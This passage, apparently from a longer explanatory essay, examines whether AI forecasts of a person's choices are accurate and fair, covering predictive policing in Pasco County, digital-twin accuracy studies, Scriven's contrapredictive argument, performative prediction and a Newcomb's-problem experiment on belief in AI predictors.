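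Police can also act on forecasts without formally punishing anyone. Some departments use PredPol, which Rubel and colleagues describe, to draw red boxes on a map where crimes are likely. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, instead used arrest histories and other police records to list likely future offenders, and sent deputies to check on them, the *Tampa Bay Times* reported in a 2020 investigation called *Targeted*. By then, the program had covered almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. Deputies had made more than 12,500 checks, including at least 21 visits to one 15-year-old's home in about five months. They fined families for things like overgrown grass. A former deputy said the aim was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue".

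Some of the families sued, and in 2024 the sheriff's office settled with four people and admitted violating their constitutional rights. The program used a crude points system, so it is poor evidence of what an accurate forecaster would do. But the families would still have a complaint if the points had been accurate, because deputies who knock on a boy's door 21 times over what he will probably do are punishing him for something he has not yet done.

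Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or on their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. The ban applies even to accurate systems. It also covers making the assessment, so a police force can't comply by promising to ignore the result.

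### Whether rules on use would be enough

A defender of the silent assistant can accept most of these complaints, because almost all of them concern what somebody does with a forecast. The seller charges more, the companies turn the applicant away, and the deputies keep knocking. Laws could forbid these acts without banning forecasts. Pettit's theory even supports this reply, since it holds that people are not at someone's mercy if a law they help to control prevents that person from interfering. A firm cap on rents would protect Ana from her landlord however well he could predict her behavior.

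Such laws would have drawbacks. If a law required the seller in the pricing example to charge everyone the same price, buyers would get their €12.50 back, but half the people would again go without the good. Banning the forecasts altogether would have the same result and would also prevent harmless uses, such as making sure the shop had enough stock.

The main difficulty is enforcing rules against misuse. An employer who withdraws an offer rarely has to explain why, so the applicant may never learn whether a forecast played a part. When misuse is this hard to detect, it can make sense to prohibit certain forecasts outright, or to stop companies from collecting the data behind them. Courts ban visitors from carrying knives for a similar reason, even though carrying a knife does not itself injure anyone.

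Pettit's followers would say that this comparison leaves something out. People who depend on a powerful person's goodwill start to watch what they say and do long before that person does anything to them. This is a real harm, and unenforceable laws will not remove it. But it arises only if people know or suspect that someone holds a forecast and is free to use it. If the assistant's maker could not use the 93% against Ana or pass it on, and she could verify this, the forecast would give nobody power over her.

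## How accurately AI predicts one person's choices

All four positions assume that the assistant's forecast is accurate. If the 93% were little better than a guess, Ana might still complain that the assistant had misjudged her. A better model would fix that, but it would not resolve complaints about accurate prediction. Critics who say that AI can't really predict individuals are therefore arguing that the dispute is premature, not defending one of the four positions. Measurements can show how far they are right.

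### How researchers build and score a model of one person

Researchers call a model of a particular person a digital twin. They usually make one by putting a lot of information about someone in a large language model's prompt and asking the model to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes two well-known examples. Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews that an AI conducted with each of 1,052 Americans. Toubia and colleagues asked each of 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions for a dataset called Twin-2K-500. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether data collected for other purposes would work, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984. Other researchers start from logs of behavior, such as phone screenshots or purchases, and some train a model on one person's log.

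To score a twin, researchers hold back some of the person's real answers and compare the twin's answers with them. If the options have no order, the twin scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On a numerical scale it usually gets partial credit:

score = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

If Ana rates her job satisfaction at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin predicts 3, the twin scores 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. A twin's accuracy is its average score over all the questions.

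Like a well-calibrated model, an accurate one can fail to tell individuals apart, for example by giving everyone the most common answer. Researchers therefore calculate a correlation for each question, which shows whether people who give higher answers also have AI twins who do. A correlation of 1 means that the twins' answers rise exactly in line with the people's, and a correlation near 0 means that the twins' answers barely help to tell people apart.

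### What 88% accuracy means

The original Twin-2K-500 twins were 71.7% accurate, which Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, also give as about 87.7% of a human benchmark. The benchmark is needed because people do not always give the same answer twice, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match them perfectly. Researchers ask people the same questions again, typically two weeks later, and divide the twin's accuracy by the people's own consistency. The result is called normalized accuracy. The consistency follows from the two published figures:

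87.7% = 71.7% / consistency, so consistency = 71.7 / 87.7 ≈ 82%

In other words, people's second answers scored about 82% against their first ones.

Normalized accuracy is the share of answers the twin predicts correctly, divided by the share that people repeat when asked again, so a twin that scores 88% is right less than 88% of the time. Scores can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question on 90% of occasions and "no" on the rest. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, the same consistency as in Twin-2K-500. A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or about 110%. A score above 100% would therefore not show that a model knew people better than they knew themselves, since this model beats the person's own previous answer only because that answer is occasionally "no".

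Park and colleagues' agents did about as well as the Twin-2K-500 twins. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the agents' normalized accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, was 83% with the interviews alone and 86% with survey answers added. Agents that had only demographic facts reached 74%, so the interviews made a real but fairly small difference. The agents scored 80% on a personality test but only 66% on economic games, which are the closest of these tests to Ana's decision because people make choices in them rather than describe themselves.

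### How much a twin knows about the individual

Peng and colleagues tried to separate knowledge of a person from knowledge of people in general. Kinzinger and Hartmann summarize their results for 164 outcomes in Twin-2K-500. Random answers scored 62.9%, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 73.4%, a model with 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and a model with the person's full survey history scored 74.8%. Hundreds of personal answers added only 1.4 percentage points to the score of the model that knew nothing about the person. The average correlation between predicted and actual answers was about 0.2.

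Predictions were more accurate in the German data. One of Kinzinger and Hartmann's models scored about 65% with no personal information and 76.2% with everything they had about each person. Their most accurate model reached 78.8%, but it scored 74.8% with basic demographic facts alone. The best correlation was 0.59, far higher than in Peng and colleagues' test. The questions may explain part of the difference, since many of those that Kinzinger and Hartmann held back concerned work, housing or migration, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model can often infer one fact about a household from the others, which is different from predicting what someone in the household will decide.

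Averages can also hide which people a model gets wrong. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire for each person. For openness to experience, on a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But two smaller models that saw no posts were off by only 0.47. Most people in the group were very open, so a model could do well on average by assuming that everyone was. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest, for whom the random scores were more accurate. These models are old, but averages can hide the same problem in newer ones.

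Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in 12 psychology experiments from Twin-2K-500. One of them tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. On average, the twins showed a framing effect of 0.94 standard deviations, not far from the human effect of 0.76, but they did not match people individually. After Wang and colleagues removed the average difference between the two descriptions, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003. The median across the experiments was 0.028, and the highest was 0.26. The twins could not make up for the loss of a tenth of the human participants.

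Newer models have not clearly solved this. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several on 17 Twin-2K-500 tasks and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as the original twins. On roughly half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than random. Many of the errors came from twins choosing the sensible option more often than people do. In a task about guessing under uncertainty, 30% of people chose the strategy with the best odds, but every model chose it. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse, but the twins' reported refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Such answers partly reflect the model's own standard of what is reasonable, so they will be wrong for people who don't share it.

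These twins are closer to the forecaster who gives everyone in Ana's position a 70% chance of declining than to the one who gives her 93%. They capture a good deal about people in general but less about any one person. Someone who feared that a twin had captured what is distinctive about them would mostly be mistaken, though they might reasonably object that it portrayed them as more typical than they are.

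### From answers to actions

Ana's assistant forecasts what she will do, and people's survey answers don't always match what they do. Four studies from 2026 test models on recorded behavior.

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used a month of phone screenshots from each of 20 people, with the aim of building assistants that help before anyone asks. They trained a separate model on each person's first two weeks and had it predict that person's actions in the fourth week. A language model then rated how similar the predicted and real actions were from 0 to 1.

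In *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used camera glasses to record about 800 hours of one volunteer's life over 126 days. They added shorter recordings of six other people and asked models to predict what each person would do next. They scored the best of three guesses on a scale where 0 is no better than randomly chosen events and 1 is a perfect match.

*BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used public records of 2,000 accounts that traded on the outcomes of events. Models had to predict which outcome each account would finally back and whether its next trade would be a purchase or a sale.

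In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 students played a game in which they repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an AI opponent or betray it. They could talk to the opponent before each choice, and they often said what they were going to do.

| What the model predicts | Score | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Next eight actions on a phone | 0.38 | 0.27 for a general model given the person's past actions |
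| Next event in someone's day | 0.38 | 0.21 for repeating the last event |
| Next ten events | 0.20 | 0.14 for repeating the last ten |
| Which outcome a wallet backs | 73.2% | 53.1% for a model without the wallet's history |
| Whether a wallet buys or sells next | 75.4% | 52.9% for a model without the wallet's history |
| What a student does after announcing a choice | 74% | 73% for assuming that everyone keeps their word |

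The scores in the first three rows are not percentages of correct predictions, and the two scores of 0.38 are on different scales. Shaikh and colleagues counted a phone prediction as broadly right if it scored at least 0.5. By that standard, 17.1% of all predictions were right, as were 26% of those the model was most confident about. That is impressive when someone could do thousands of different things next, but the model was still usually wrong, even when it was confident.

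Personal history mattered more here than in the surveys. A model that Shaikh and colleagues trained on ten people scored about 0.26 on five others. Models trained on those five people's own histories scored about 0.38, although the two tests are not strictly comparable. Some people were much easier to predict than others, with individual scores from 0.30 to 0.46.

### How far ahead models can see

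Shaikh and colleagues always predicted eight actions of about 15 seconds each, or roughly two minutes in total, so their results do not show how quickly accuracy falls after that. Meng and colleagues compared shorter and longer predictions. The best score fell by about half as predictions extended from one event to ten, and the advantage over simple repetition shrank from 0.17 to 0.06.

For the main volunteer, the models also predicted short events better than long ones. The best score for the next event was 0.51 when events lasted a few seconds and 0.30 when they were major activities averaging about 39 minutes. Over ten of these activities, or about seven hours, the best score was 0.13, compared with 0.06 for assuming that the last event would happen again. Allowing three guesses also helped the models. With one guess, the best score for the volunteer's next event was 0.28, not much above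 the 0.21 for assuming repetition.

The models did best when the volunteer continued with something or followed a routine. They did worst when the volunteer stopped working to eat, sleep or go out, because they tended to predict that the work would continue. This is a serious limitation in predicting choices, since people are often making a decision when they change course. Months of recordings did not help much. In a test with one of the models, most of the improvement came from the latest 100 events, which suggests that it was mainly following what the volunteer was already doing.

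People find this difficult too. On a sample of 24 moments, four observers who saw the same information as the models, plus a short video clip, averaged 0.28. The volunteer, who had lived through the events, scored 0.34 and the best model 0.35, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample this size. This gives some support to the idea that a model can predict a person about as well as they can predict themselves, but only for everyday events, and neither did it well.

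### Trades, purchases and promises

Personal history improved predictions most in trading, where it raised accuracy from barely better than a coin toss to about three in four. Yang and colleagues found that a short profile of a wallet worked best for predicting which outcome it would back, while a list of its recent trades worked best for predicting its next trade. But a model with no history is easy to beat. Predicting that each wallet will do what it usually does might also have beaten it, without any insight into anyone's reasons. Some wallets may also belong to several people or to a trading program.

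Shopping seems to be predictable for similar reasons. *Large Behavior Model* (Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a model that their company, Amity, trained on the purchases of 1,500 retail customers. In one test, its accuracy was close to chance when the prompt contained no relevant evidence, about 60% when the prompt named similar products, and 95.9% when a line in the prompt explicitly stated the similarity. GPT-5.5 reached 73.4% with the same line. The company has an interest in good results, but these suggest that much of the success came from the evidence in the prompt, since a model has little left to work out once it is told that a product closely resembles what someone buys.

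The game is the most revealing test because it includes cases where people's words and their past behavior conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that models could predict choices fairly well from past decisions alone. Given one round in which a student cooperated and one in which a student did not, the models ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time. Adding the conversations brought no detectable improvement overall, but it changed which predictions were wrong. Accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when students kept their word and fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

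The students kept their word in 470 of the 646 rounds in which they announced a choice, so someone who believed every announcement would have been right 73% of the time. The models did almost no better, at 74%. Carla, who consulted relapse statistics instead of taking Ben's word, would have gained very little from a sophisticated forecast in this experiment, at least on average.

The models' predictions were worst in the 53 rounds when a student announced a choice they had not yet made in that game. From past decisions alone, the models gave an average 13% chance that the student would follow through. After reading the conversation, they gave 69%. Students actually followed through 40% of the time, so the first estimate was too low and the second too high. An assistant could make either mistake if Ana, after years of staying put, announced that she was taking the job. Showing the models what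 each student had said and then done in earlier rounds worked best as a remedy, lowering the average estimate to 40%.

The models also failed to predict how much students' behavior depended on their opponent. Students cooperated in 71% of rounds with an agreeable opponent and 55% with an extraverted one, but the models predicted about 64% for both. These errors canceled out, so the average prediction was almost exactly right.

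### Choices that people make only once

Models can now usefully predict some of a person's choices when they have a record of that person making the same kind of choice many times, especially if there are only a few options. They are much less reliable at predicting when someone will break a routine, what someone will be doing later in the day, and how an unusual person will answer a question. Better models and richer records will probably improve accuracy in all of these cases, though so far they have improved it more for behavior than for survey answers.

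None of these studies tested a choice like Ana's about whether to move to another city for a job. The participants answered questionnaires, used their phones, traded, shopped and played games, and they could repeat most of these activities the next day. People rarely decide whether to move for a job, and Ana's mail may contain no earlier example. The assistant would have to rely mainly on what other people did in similar situations, and knowledge of the individual has been hardest to demonstrate in such cases.

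Her decision about whether to move might still be easier to predict than what she does in an afternoon. She could pick up her phone at any moment for no particular reason, whereas her ties to her sister, flat and choir change slowly and directly affect whether she moves. But people think harder about large decisions, and may discover reasons that could not be inferred from their records. The evidence from phones and games does not show which of these matters more.

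Normalized accuracy cannot settle it either, because nobody can make Ana the same offer two weeks later and see whether she gives the same answer. But researchers could check whether such forecasts are calibrated by making them for many people with job offers. They could start with the German panel, which has followed people's work and family lives for four decades. Kinzinger and Hartmann used only data from 2023, but a similar study could give a model someone's answers up to a certain year and have it predict what they did next.

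These results therefore don't justify an assistant today predicting Ana's decision with 93% confidence. The objections that an accurate forecast disrespects her or closes her future thus apply to a largely hypothetical case. The results do less to ease worries about power, because a company can profit from forecasts that are often wrong about individuals. In the pricing example, the seller increased revenue by a quarter knowing only which half of the buyers each person belonged to.

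## Whether a prediction changes the choice it predicts

Researchers tested digital twins and action predictors on forecasts that the participants never saw, but Ana might see hers. If the assistant tells her on Tuesday that there is a 93% chance she will decline, hearing the forecast may make it wrong, even if it would have been accurate had she not heard it. She might decline because the number makes accepting seem unrealistic, which would support the worry that forecasts limit people's futures. She might also accept to prove the assistant wrong, which would suggest that people can escape a forecast once they know about it.

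### Forecasting someone to their face

Suppose Ana resolves to accept an offer if the assistant says she will decline it, and to decline it if the assistant says she will accept. However much the assistant knows about her, it cannot correctly tell her which she will do. It can still make a correct private prediction, by telling her that she will decline while expecting her to accept.

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) calls people contrapredictive if they care more about falsifying a forecast than about which option they end up with. They can react to a forecast without being told it. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a bad driver reveals what he expects, and the driver may take more care as a result. If a friend says only that he knows whether you will marry someone, you can't tell which choice would prove him wrong, but you can toss a coin. If you choose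 among n options with equal probability, he will be right on average only one time in n.

Scriven's main argument is about forecasts that nobody reveals. Suppose Ana knows everything the assistant knows about her and can calculate just as well.

1. Assume that the assistant's information implies that Ana will decline, and that this is true.
2. Ana has the same information, so she can work out that the assistant expects her to decline.
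3. She wants to falsify the forecast and is able to, so she accepts.
4. The forecast is therefore false, which contradicts the assumption.

The same reasoning rules out a correct forecast that Ana will accept, so the assistant's information must imply either a false forecast or none. Scriven thought this was worse for the predictor than having to keep quiet: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He thought determinism could still be true, since somebody could explain Ana's choice exactly afterwards, but that it does not make everything predictable. He added that even God could foresee a contrapredictive person's choices only by keeping the forecast from them or removing their ability to defy it.

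Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this argument. To predict Ana, the assistant has to work out the result of her calculation, which includes her attempt to reproduce the assistant's calculation. To defy the prediction, Ana has to finish reproducing the assistant's calculation, which includes hers. Scriven assumes that both can finish. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe this, and took the argument's strange conclusion as a reason to reject the premise. If the assistant finishes and Ana doesn't, she has no forecast to defy, and the assistant can predict her correctly. If the assistant doesn't finish, it can only guess.

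They granted that for any predictor there could be someone it cannot predict. But it does not follow that there could be someone no predictor can predict. Similarly, for any number there is a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others.

This reply fits Ana's situation because she has neither the assistant's data about other people nor its computing power. She might guess that it predicts she will decline, but she cannot reproduce its calculation. So if the forecast is kept secret, she has no reliable way to defy it, although she can still take the job.

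Probabilistic forecasts are also harder to defy than definite ones, because a single choice cannot refute them. Scriven answered that someone who makes many choices could respond to a forecast of r% by doing the thing (100 − r)% of the time. But a forecast of 50% would still be accurate, because 100 − 50 is also 50, though it would not be useful.

### Announcements that come true

Forecasts about groups often influence the people they describe. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the answer that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave in 1954, and Herbert Simon gave independently for elections: a forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a figure that will be correct after they react.

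Suppose that people are less inclined to vote when they expect others to, so that turnout depends on the figure a pollster announces:

turnout = 0.8 − 0.4 × announced turnout

If the pollster announces 70%, turnout will be 0.8 − 0.28, or 52%. The pollster's forecast p will be right only if p = 0.8 − 0.4p. This gives 1.4p = 0.8, so p is about 0.57. If the pollster announces 57%, about 57% of people will vote.

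Simon's argument for the general case can be shown on a square graph, with the announced figure on the horizontal axis and the actual figure on the vertical axis. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two figures are equal. Any unbroken curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge and stays inside the square must meet the diagonal. A correct announcement therefore exists as long as the outcome changes with the announcement without sudden jumps.

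Scriven objected that the vote may not change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose a candidate will get 53% of the vote if the forecast puts her below 50%, but only 48% if it puts her at 50% or more, because some of her supporters will then desert her. Any forecast that is announced will be wrong. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) argues that a correct public forecast may also not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

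Even when a correct figure exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Voters' reactions are hard to predict. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) describes both a bandwagon effect, in which voters move toward the party that is ahead in the polls, and an underdog effect, in which they move toward one that is behind. Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

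The same method could work for Ana if she is only mildly contrary. Suppose her chance of declining is 93% if nobody tells her anything, and 0.97 − 0.2p if the assistant tells her that the probability is p. If it announces 93%, her chance of declining falls to about 78%, so the announcement is wrong. If it announces 81%, the announcement is correct, because her chance of declining is then about 81%. The assistant can therefore correctly expect 93% if it stays silent and still announce 81% if it speaks. But it would need to know how Ana responds to forecasts about herself, and her mail and calendar may contain no evidence of that.

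### Models that change their own data

Machine learning usually assumes that using a model does not change the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and calls predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative". For example, a bank that estimates a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely even if the borrower never sees the estimate.

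They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that θ* itself produces:

θ* minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, where z comes from D(θ*)

A company that retrains a stable model on fresh data will get the same model back. Companies routinely retrain models when their predictions drift, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

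ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, retraining settles on one model if people's reactions to the predictions are weak enough compared with how sharply the loss curves.

In the pollster's problem, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1, and it is 0.4. A pollster who started at 70% and then always announced the latest turnout would announce 52%, 59%, 56% and then 57%, getting closer to the correct figure each time. If turnout were instead 1 minus the announced figure, ε would be 1 and the guarantee would fail. A pollster who started at 30% would then alternate between 30% and 70% forever, when the correct figure is 50%.

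If everyone does the opposite of what the model predicts, as Ana did above, no single stable model exists. A forecaster can get around this by choosing at random among several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains that such a mixture is stable when no single model would have done better on the data that the whole mixture produced. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability however people react.

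*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a similar result for calibration. A forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even if people react to them in sudden jumps, but the predictions may be worthless. For example, an assistant might tell each of thousands of contrary users, at random, that their chance of declining is either 49.9% or 50.1%. If each user then makes the choice with the lower stated probability, about half of them decline. Rounded to whole percentages, every forecast is 50%, so the forecasts are calibrated but don't help anyone tell who will decline.

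Perdomo also warns that a forecaster's predictions can match outcomes so well that the forecaster seems to have had no influence on them. Good calibration therefore cannot show whether the forecasts changed people's choices.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues give a coin-tossing example that can be restated for people. Suppose that 70% of a group would say yes without any forecast, and that each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50% raises that share by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable, because exactly 75% then say yes. A forecast of 83% is too high, since only about 77% say yes, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188. The error is lower because the higher forecast leads more people to say yes, which makes the group easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed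 to learning.

### An accurate model that harms patients

A medical forecast can harm patients and still seem justified because it proves accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and decides to treat only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse prospects, so they don't get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the treatment would have helped these patients.

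These invented figures illustrate what happens to the model's score. Half of the patients have slow tumors, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast tumors, and 40% of them survive that long with treatment and 20% without it.

| | Survival, slow tumors | Survival, fast tumors | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, when everyone gets treatment | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
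| After, when only slow tumors get it | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises because the patients with poor forecasts now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that its model was working better.

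A calibration check would reveal the change at first, because the model forecasts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model will forecast 20%, doctors will keep withholding treatment, and 20% will survive. The model will then be calibrated and performatively stable while still harming the same group of patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, without retraining, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where that made no difference to patients. A useful model may therefore become less accurate. If doctors give cholesterol drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, some of those people will avoid one, and the model will look less accurate because it helped them. Van Amsterdam and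 colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

Unlike the companies in Véliz's hiring example, the hospital had a forecast that was accurate before anyone used it. So even a forecast proven accurate on old data may not be safe to act on.

### Newcomb's problem with real money

All these effects depend on a forecast's content, but people might also act differently merely because they believe a forecast exists. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

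*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes the original version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with a good record has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right. Under causal decision theory, which judges options by their effects, you should take both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and you will be $1,000 better off whatever it contains. Under evidential decision theory, which judges options by what they are evidence of, you should take only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find a million in it.

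Naito and Shirado used smaller sums. Box A always held $1, and Box B held $3 or nothing.

| Participant's choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Participants were told that the AI had already made its prediction and that nothing they did could change the contents of Box B. They did not see the prediction before choosing.

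The first study had 200 participants. Half read that an AI would predict their choice, and watched a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. The rest read that a random wheel would decide what went into Box B. In the AI group, 41% chose only Box B, compared with 26% in the other group.

The second study, with 601 participants, also tested whether talking to the AI changed people's choices. Some participants answered eight questions from a chatbot about their last expensive purchase and their attitudes to luck and regret. The chatbot then told them it knew what they would do. Of these participants, 42% took only Box B, compared with 45% of those who were simply told about an AI. With a random generator, 15.3% took only Box B, whether or not they had first tried it out. Across both studies, describing the predictor as an AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval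 2.45 to 4.70).

In the third study, 303 people read three hypothetical scenarios. In one, which resembles Ana's situation, they have finished their interviews at one company and been invited to interview at another they like just as much. The first company makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. It has already made its final decision, but they don't know what it is, and they must choose whether to decline the second interview. The other scenarios involved a mobile data plan and a freelancing platform. Across all three, people gave up the extra option in 10.6% of cases when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when human experts had, so the effect is not specific to AI.

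The fourth study had 201 participants, who played the box game for five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and the share who did so stayed about the same. For the rest, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. In that group, the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round, still twice the 15.3% who did so with the random generator in the second study. Over the five rounds, the share of all choices that matched the AI's prediction rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

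Naito and Shirado describe this rise as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came from the group whom the AI always predicted would take both boxes, and who therefore kept finding Box B empty. After that experience, taking both is sensible whatever one believes about AI. The prediction helped bring about the behavior it described, but it did so by determining whether Box B contained money.

No AI predicted anyone's choice in any of these studies. In the first, the software gave every participant in the AI group the same prediction. The results therefore come from people's belief in prediction and do not measure the effect of accurate forecasts.

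### Why people left a dollar behind

Naito and Shirado say that over 40% of participants treated AI as an authority on their own behavior. The true figure is probably lower, because about 18% of people in the first two studies took only Box B when a random device filled it. The AI's presence therefore accounts for roughly 25 percentage points.

Some of those people may have treated their choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Someone who reasons this way, and thinks the AI has probability p of being right whichever option they choose, should expect 3p dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from taking both. Taking only Box B has the higher expected payoff when p is above 2/3. If they think the AI is 80% accurate, they should expect $2.40 from one box and $1.60 from two.

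However, participants in Naito and Shirado's second study estimated, on average, that the AI would predict them correctly 62% to 63% of the time. At that level, even evidential reasoning favors taking both boxes. People who took one box also did not clearly have more faith in the AI than people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they linked their final choice to the AI's prediction. Their best statistical model mixes causal and evidential reasoning, but it fits the data only slightly better than a purely evidential one.

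Other participants seem to have misunderstood the problem. One person who read the freelancing scenario wrote that "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both", although the scenario said the decision was already final. That is a mistake about cause and effect, but it might also be reasonable distrust, since people know that companies sometimes change decisions they have described as final.

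A third group took only Box B to defy the AI. Several of them explained that they expected it to predict a cautious choice, so they did the opposite. Because they made the same choice as people who deferred to the AI, the results don't distinguish the two groups. If they had been right about the prediction, Box B would have been empty and they would have lost a dollar. They resemble Scriven's contrapredictives, except that they had to guess the prediction they were defying. Their remarks show that some people resist being predicted, but not how many. To measure this, researchers could make a real forecast for each participant, show it to a random half of them, and compare how often people in each half act as forecast.

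The people who took one box probably did not lose any autonomy. They had two options throughout, and many could give a reason for their choice. Neal thinks that taking one box is a mistake when the predictor is merely good at spotting statistical patterns. He would take one box only if the predictor simulated his thoughts so faithfully that he could not tell whether he was the person or the simulation. But people can make a mistake in decision theory and still govern themselves, and philosophers have defended both choices for more than fifty years. People with higher AI literacy or a greater taste for risk were more likely to take one box, while beliefs about free will and determinism did not predict the choice. The finding about AI literacy also counts against the idea that the effect comes from ignorance about AI.

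Naito and Shirado also suggest that AI predictions narrow the futures people consider, but they measured which boxes people took, not which possibilities they considered. One participant did describe something like narrowing. They would normally have taken both boxes for safety, but decided they could do well only by suppressing that wish and committing to Box B. Someone who habitually suppresses their own preferences to suit an imagined predictor might well be less autonomous on Frankfurt's or Christman's account, but a single choice over a few dollars can't show whether people form such a habit.

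The most likely threat to participants' autonomy in the experiment was the false statement that an AI had predicted their choice. Prunkl counts deception among the threats to authenticity, and this deception could also cost participants money. Naito and Shirado calculate that the choices people made in the AI groups reduced their earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the AI predicted, compared with everyone taking both boxes. These figures assume that the AI makes the same prediction for everybody. With a real predictor that was right 90% of the time, people who took one box would have averaged $2.70 and people who took both $1.30. A causal decision theorist would still say that each person who took one box could have had a dollar more by taking both.

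### What a secret forecast can change

The paradoxes of announcement don't arise if nobody tells Ana the 93% forecast, but Naito and Shirado's results suggest that just knowing her assistant forecasts her decisions may still affect her thinking. Their participants never saw a prediction before choosing, but they knew there was supposed to be one, and many of them changed their behavior. The forecast itself still passes the removal test, because the participants' behavior changed even though no real forecast was made. An assistant that only pretended to forecast Ana's decisions could have the same effect on her.

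Participants also had a reason to care about the prediction, because it determined how much money was in Box B. The assistant's forecast does not affect Ana's job offer, so it would give even an evidential reasoner in her position no reason to choose differently. That would change if she believed employers used such forecasts to decide who gets an offer. Like the people who declined the second interview, she might start turning down opportunities in order to look like the kind of candidate an employer wants, even if no employer had ever made a forecast about her.

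## Whether an accurate predictor can avoid manipulating

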